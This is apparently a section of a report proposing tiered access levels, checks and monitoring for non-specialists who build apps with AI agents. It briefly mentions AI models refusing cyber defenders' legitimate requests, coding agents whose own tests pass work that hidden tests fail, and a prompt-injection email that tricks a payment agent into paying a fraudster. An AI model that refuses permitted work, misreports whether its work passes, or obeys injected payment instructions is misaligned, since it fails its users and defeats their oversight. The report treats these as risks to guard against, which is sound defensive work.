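The procedure below combines the evidence on testing users, approving actions, containing damage and checking apps into one sequence of steps. It is not a published standard, and nobody has tested it as a whole. Non-specialists seem to have little else to follow. IT Masters Mag's *AWS y Superblocks llevan el vibe coding a la empresa* reports that in June 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, warned that security frameworks for AI offer no specific, accessible guidance to business users who build and publish apps without professional oversight.

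### Five questions about a project

Whoever sets the level should ask these questions in order:

1. Whose data can the agent or the app reach? It may be invented, the user's own, or other people's.
2. Whose money can it spend or send to the wrong place, and how much?
3. Who can reach the app?
4. What could it do that nobody can undo?
5. What has this user shown they can notice and restore?

The access level depends on the most serious answer to the questions about data, money, audience and whether actions can be undone. For example, an app that stores medical test results needs the strictest level even if it has only two users and takes no payments.

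The answers should describe everything the agent can reach, even if the user plans to use only part of it. A shop owner who connects her mailbox so that an agent can read invoices also gives it access to her customers' emails.

The planted-fault test and the recovery drill help answer the last question. The answer changes how much help the user needs within a level, but not the level itself.

### Four access levels

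| Level | Data | Connections | Audience | Required checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice | Invented, or already public | None to real accounts or files | The user and anyone she shows it to | Confirm that the project is private |
| Personal | The user's own | Read-only, or changes she can undo | The user alone | Restore something from a copy that the agent cannot touch |
| Group | Ordinary details that the whole group could see without harm | A login that the platform manages, and no payments | People the user has named | Automatic security checks and the user's own tests before each new version |
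| Reviewed | Sensitive details, or anything the public enters | Payments and other actions that nobody can undo | Anyone | A specialist's review before launch and after any change to data, login or payments |

At the practice level, a mistake wastes little more than time and usage fees, so anyone can have this access without a test. But a local agent that can open the user's tax records is not at this level, even if the app it is writing contains only made-up names.

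The personal level suits a household budget or a search through old notes. An agent that reads a mailbox belongs at this level only if it writes drafts for the user to send and has no other way to pass on what it has read. Access should also end with the task. The University of Vermont's *Agentic AI Guidance* tells people to give an agent only the files, data and applications it needs, and to remove the access afterwards.

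At the group level, the hosting company checks visitors before they reach the app, so the login doesn't depend on code the agent wrote. But broken access control inside the app could still show one member another's record. The person setting the level should therefore ask whether it would be acceptable for everyone in the group to see everything in the app. If not, the user should leave out details that could do harm if other members saw them, or move to the reviewed level.

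Two kinds of project can skip specialist review with little risk. A public page, such as the club's race calendar, can go online after an automatic check confirms that it stores nothing, accepts nothing from visitors except clicks, and connects to no account. An agent can also make small purchases at the personal level with a prepaid card, if the card holds only the user's own money and she can afford to lose all of it.

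### Why the stakes should set the limit

A user's skill affects the risk much less than what the app holds. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, beginners missed 83% of silent failures and advanced programmers missed 43%. If those rates applied to the club's page, replacing a beginner with an advanced programmer would roughly halve the chance of missing any one fault. Cutting the database from 300 people to five would reduce the harm from a breach by a factor of 60, assuming the same harm per person.

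The comparison is rough and probably favours skill, because the experiment didn't include security faults, which careful testing often misses.

Stakes are also easier to establish. A platform that hosts an app can check whether the app has a database, takes payments or is open to the public, but not how observant its owner is, and asking her is unlikely to help. In a survey of 1,250 office workers at large organisations, PagerDuty (2026) found that 72% believed they had better "AI IQ" at work than their own technical teams. PagerDuty sells software to technical teams, but the result fits the overconfidence that researchers found in experiments.

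Skill still matters within each level:

- At the personal level, a user who fails the recovery drill should work on copies of her files.
- At the group level, a user who passes both tests can publish new versions once the automatic checks are clean. A user who fails needs someone else to test each version.
- At the reviewed level, a user who passes can do some of the testing and save the specialist time, but she can't replace the specialist.

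People with security training count as specialists and can review apps for colleagues, which addresses the concern that a skilled person may find it unfair to face the same limit as a beginner. Another specialist should still review any app a specialist builds at the reviewed level, because a builder can easily overlook the same thing twice.

### Four cases

| Project | Most serious answer | Verdict |
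|---|---|---|
| A teacher's quiz page | Anyone can open it, but it stores nothing | Publish after an automatic check |
| The club membership app | It takes payments and strangers can join | Reviewed level as planned, or group level with less in it |
| A clinic receptionist's booking tool | It stores patients' details | Practice level only, until a specialist has reviewed it |
| A shop owner's agent that pays suppliers | Nobody can be sure of reversing a payment | The agent prepares payments and the owner makes them |

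The teacher wants 20 history questions that her pupils can answer on their phones. The page needs no names or login, and each pupil's answers can disappear when the page closes. The worst likely fault is that the page marks a wrong answer as right, and she knows enough history to catch this by checking all 20 questions. She can publish the page openly without a specialist.

She might next ask for the app to save everyone's marks. It would then hold children's details that the whole class should not see, so it would need the reviewed level and the school's agreement. It would be much simpler for pupils to show her their scores on the screen.

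The club secretary's original plan includes home addresses, subscriptions and a form that strangers can use to join. Any one of these requires a specialist. If the club can't find one, she can build a smaller version at the group level. It would hold members' names and email addresses and let in only people she has invited. New applicants could email her, and members could pay by bank transfer.

This version is less convenient, and the secretary would have to match payments to names herself. But if the app's access control failed, members would see each other's email addresses, which most clubs could tolerate. Anyone who couldn't accept that, such as a member hiding from a former partner, should be able to stay out of the app. The secretary should also keep a copy of the list elsewhere, because a fault could let members change records as well as read them.

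The receptionist's tool would record who is coming to the clinic and when. These details would be sensitive even without the reason for each visit, because the name of the clinic may reveal the illness. A lost booking could also delay someone's treatment. One app that Deng and colleagues examined, a healthcare provider's platform, exposed a large volume of customer information. Another fault in the app would have let an attacker take full control of the system behind it.

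Even an app built with an approved tool may need its own security review. BYU-Idaho, a US university, tells staff that any app they vibe-code is a new app and needs one if it uses private data. The receptionist can still build a version with invented patients to show a developer, or the supplier of a ready-made booking system, what the front desk needs. If the clinic can't pay for a review or a suitable system, it should keep its current method.

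Most of the money at risk is the shop owner's own, so she may accept risks that a clinic can't accept for its patients. But a large payment to a fraudster could still leave her unable to pay her staff. Prompt injection makes such a payment more likely. For example, an email might claim that a regular supplier has changed banks. A rule that limits payees only by name would not stop the payment, because the agent has permission to pay that supplier.

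The agent should therefore read copies of the invoices and prepare a list, and the owner should pay using account details she has saved herself. If she later wants automatic payments, a specialist should first arrange for the bank to allow payments only to the listed accounts and to enforce a spending limit.

### Moving between levels

An access level applies to one user and one project, and it needs review when either changes. Five rules cover most cases:

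- Complete the checks for a higher level before granting it. The University of Georgia requires approval before anyone connects a custom app to its core systems in real time.
- Ask the five questions again whenever the data, connections or audience change. The University of Georgia treats a dashboard as a small "edge tool" if it shows data that a unit already has, but not if it has its own live connection to a core system or several units use it.
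- Don't count time without a reported problem as a check. A silent failure can last for months.
- If a failure exposes or damages real data, return the project to the practice level immediately. Restore its access only after someone has found the cause and repeated the checks.
- When another person takes over the project, test that person too.

The person who notices a failure should be able to lower the agent's access level without asking permission. If they take the club's page offline unnecessarily, members go without it for an evening, but waiting for a committee meeting could leave members' details exposed for weeks.

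### What employers already do with low-code tools

Employers faced a similar problem before AI agents. Low-code tools let staff build apps by arranging ready-made parts on a screen, and managers call these staff "citizen developers". AI has made such work easier. ITPro's *The new shadow IT* cites a September 2026 Pave survey of US employees who used AI at work but had jobs outside IT, software engineering and cybersecurity. Of these employees, 22% had built an AI-generated app for work.

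The Maine Office of Information Technology's *Microsoft Low-Code Governance* (2021) sorts state employees' apps into four colours by how complex they are and how badly their failure would disrupt work. Individual staff look after green and yellow apps, with other experienced users helping to support the yellow ones. The technology office oversees red apps and builds and maintains black ones.

Before a red or black app goes live, it needs an entry in the state's inventory, separate copies for testing and real use, and a certificate covering security and accessibility. The office aims to finish the security and accessibility tests within two weeks. This target is worth copying, because people are more likely to wait for a review if they know when it will end.

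Maine's colours would work less well for vibe-coded apps, because they measure the harm done when an app stops working. A simple list of patients for one employee might score low on both complexity and disruption, although a leak could be disastrous. Maine's questions about sensitive data are for apps entering the red and black categories. Its other limits, such as its rules on which services an app can connect to, might still apply to the list, but asking about data first would be more reliable. The University of Idaho's *Development using AI tools* does this by classifying data as low, moderate or high risk.

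Microsoft's *Evolving Power Platform Governance for AI Agents* extends low-code rules to agents, using three zones. Individuals experiment in isolated environments, teams work under tighter limits on connections, and the IT department monitors agents intended for wider use. According to ITPro, the research firm Gartner proposed a similar approach in 2025, in which IT becomes more involved as agents become more complex and important.

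This agreement shows that organisations find such levels practical, but it does not show that the levels prevent harm. Neither Maine nor Microsoft gives figures for leaks, lost data or broken apps before and after the rules. Microsoft also sells the tools its guidance describes. An employer that introduces levels should record incidents from the start so it can later tell whether the levels helped.

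### What graduated driver licensing shows

Better evidence that limits on beginners can work comes from road safety. Graduated driver licensing lets new drivers start in safer conditions and adds riskier ones, such as driving at night, in stages. *Graduated driver licensing for reducing motor vehicle crashes among young drivers* (Russell, Vandermeer and Hartling, 2022) reviewed 34 studies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Australia, all of which reported fewer crashes.

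Among 16-year-olds, the overall crash rate fell by a median of 15.5% in the first year, with a range of 8% to 27% across five studies. The injury crash rate fell by a median of 21%, with a wider range of 2% to 46%. These rates are per person in the age group, including those who don't drive, so part of the fall may have come from fewer 16-year-olds driving. However, rates per licensed driver generally fell too.

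The review also found that stronger programmes seemed to reduce deaths more. It could not determine which restrictions mattered most, so it does not show whether an employer should limit data, audience or connections first.

Training alone may lead people to take up a risky activity sooner. *School-based driver education for the prevention of traffic crashes* (Roberts and Kwan, 2001) reviewed three trials with 17,965 participants. In a New Zealand trial, young men who received driver education got their licences after 111 days, compared with 300 days for those who did not. For young women, the figures were 105 and 415 days. Earlier licences mean more time on the road at a young age. Similarly, a short course on app builders could lead more staff to publish apps before it makes them better at finding faults. An employer that offers a course should set access levels first.

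The comparison with driving has limits:

- A driver usually knows about a crash at once, but an app can expose records for months without its owner noticing.
- Driving gives constant practice in controlling a car, while someone who lets an agent do the work may get little practice in checking it.
- A car behaves much the same from week to week, while a vendor can change an agent's model or defaults overnight.
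- A licence lets a person drive at any time, while an access level covers only one project.

Non-specialists should not gain wider access to AI agents through time alone, which is how many young drivers gain fuller driving privileges. But like young drivers, they can start early if the first conditions limit the harm they can do.

### Restricted access to cyber features

AI companies also set access levels, but for a different purpose. In February, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a pilot that uses identity and trust to decide who can use its models for potentially dangerous cybersecurity work. In April, OpenAI added tiers for people who could prove they defended computer systems. Those in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes this as a move from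 restricting what models do towards verifying who uses them.

OpenAI took the same approach with its GPT-6 Astra model in September. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that a small group, including the US government and others who protect critical infrastructure, had full access to the model's cyber capabilities.

These tiers sort people by how likely they are to misuse the model, not by whether they could notice an agent's mistake or restore what it deleted. A security engineer at a power company may qualify and still lose a database by accident. The club secretary threatens nobody and would have no reason to apply, but she needs more protection from accidents than the engineer does.

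OpenAI tries to limit accidents in other ways, such as training the model to understand the limits of a task, according to Saachi Jain, who oversees safety at the company (Business Standard, *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails*). An employer needs both kinds of protection, because checking employees' identities shows who is using an agent but not whether they could take a faulty app offline.

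### How access levels fail

The strictest levels have no effect on work that nobody reports. In PagerDuty's survey, 66% of respondents said they had used AI tools at work when company policy did not allow it, and 39% said they would rather use AI without telling anyone than risk a refusal. The true extent is uncertain. *25% Of Employees Are Using Unapproved AI Apps At Work* (McDade, 2025) reports a survey of 5,000 workers by the password company 1Password, in which only one in four were using AI apps without IT oversight. The surveys differed in their questions and respondents, so neither figure shows how many of a given employer's staff do this.

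Some staff use personal accounts because their employer offers nothing else. In a study described by Fortune (2025), employees at more than 90% of companies regularly used personal AI tools for work, while only 40% of companies had bought official subscriptions. An employer that wants staff to follow its access levels should therefore provide an approved tool for the practice level on the first day.

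The employer should also make it safe for staff to disclose existing apps. TCEA, an association for technology in schools, says that "disclosure must be easier than hiding". Alex Bakker, an analyst at the advisory firm ISG, told ITPro that he expects companies to offer an "AI App Amnesty", under which staff hand useful apps to the IT department to maintain. TechTarget's *Research shows the vibe coding security crisis CIOs can't ignore* recommends starting with a list of apps, compiled by asking staff rather than auditing them. The employer can then check card statements for subscriptions to app builders to find apps missing from the list.

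An app can also outgrow its access level without anyone deciding it should. A colleague forwards the link, another team starts using the app, and within a month people depend on an app nobody has reviewed. TechTarget quotes Tom Levi, a security officer at CYE, who says builders may not realise that others can forward a link, or may connect a whole folder when the tool needs only five fields. The best defence is a login limited to named people, because new people can't use the app until someone adds them.

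Checks can become routine even when everyone follows the rules. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. Some said they checked carefully at first and stopped once the system seemed to do a good job. Others realised only afterwards that they had stopped. One started checking again after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

The automatic checks for the group level should come from a separate tool, with tests that the building agent did not write, because the agent that built the app cannot be relied on to check it. *FeatureArc* (2026) tested coding agents on software that they had to extend in stages. When an earlier stage had failed, the agents did not notice the error in 94.9% of the stages that followed. They noticed it in 50 stages and repaired it in 34 of those. Of the stages where an agent's own tests targeted every requirement, 45%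 still failed the researchers' hidden tests.

Finally, access levels can hold back people who would have done good work. *Vibe Coding in Production* (Basgen and Frain, 2026) describes university problems that are too small for a six-figure contract but too complex for a spreadsheet. People who understand such a problem may now be able to build the software themselves. Restrictions have caused similar trouble in cybersecurity, where AI models have often refused defenders' legitimate requests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

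This failure is hard to notice because nobody reports an app that was never built. An employer can record how long reviews take and how many people give up while waiting. If specialists approve nearly every app without changes, the limits may be too strict, or the specialists may have stopped looking closely. Giving them an app with a planted fault helps the employer tell which.

### What to monitor

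The thresholds in this list are starting points, and an organisation should adjust them as it learns from its own incidents:

| What to watch | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Data | A new field for home addresses, health, payments or children's details | Hold the new version and ask the five questions again |
| Audience | The first user from outside the named group | Remove that access until someone has set a new level |
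| New connections | A request to connect another account or add a key | Approve it before the agent can use it |
| Old connections | A month without use | Remove the connection |
| Recovery | A monthly practice restore that fails | Stop the agent from changing real data until a restore works |
| Checks | A user or specialist who misses a planted fault | Have someone else do the checks until that person passes a new test |
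| Unlisted apps | A subscription to an app builder on an expense claim | Invite the employee to register the app without penalty |
| Delays | A review that takes more than two weeks | Offer a lower-level version in the meantime and find another reviewer |
| Ownership | The named person leaves | Appoint and test a successor, or take the app offline |
| Product changes | An update that affects permissions, data or publishing | Check again that the agent asks before a harmless action |
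| Complaints | One credible report that someone saw another person's private record | Take the app offline the same day |

A large employer may struggle to apply this list because it doesn't know what its staff have built. In a survey of 200 security chiefs by Nokod (2026), 80% of teams did not have a full view of the agents behind their core business. Nokod sells security for such agents, so it has an interest in a high figure, but listing the apps that staff have built is still the first step.

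The rowing club has only one app to watch. Lovable hosts it and could automatically warn the secretary about new data fields, connections and visitors, but the committee would have to do the rest. Before each season, a second member could ask the agent to plant a fault in a practice copy and see whether the secretary finds it.
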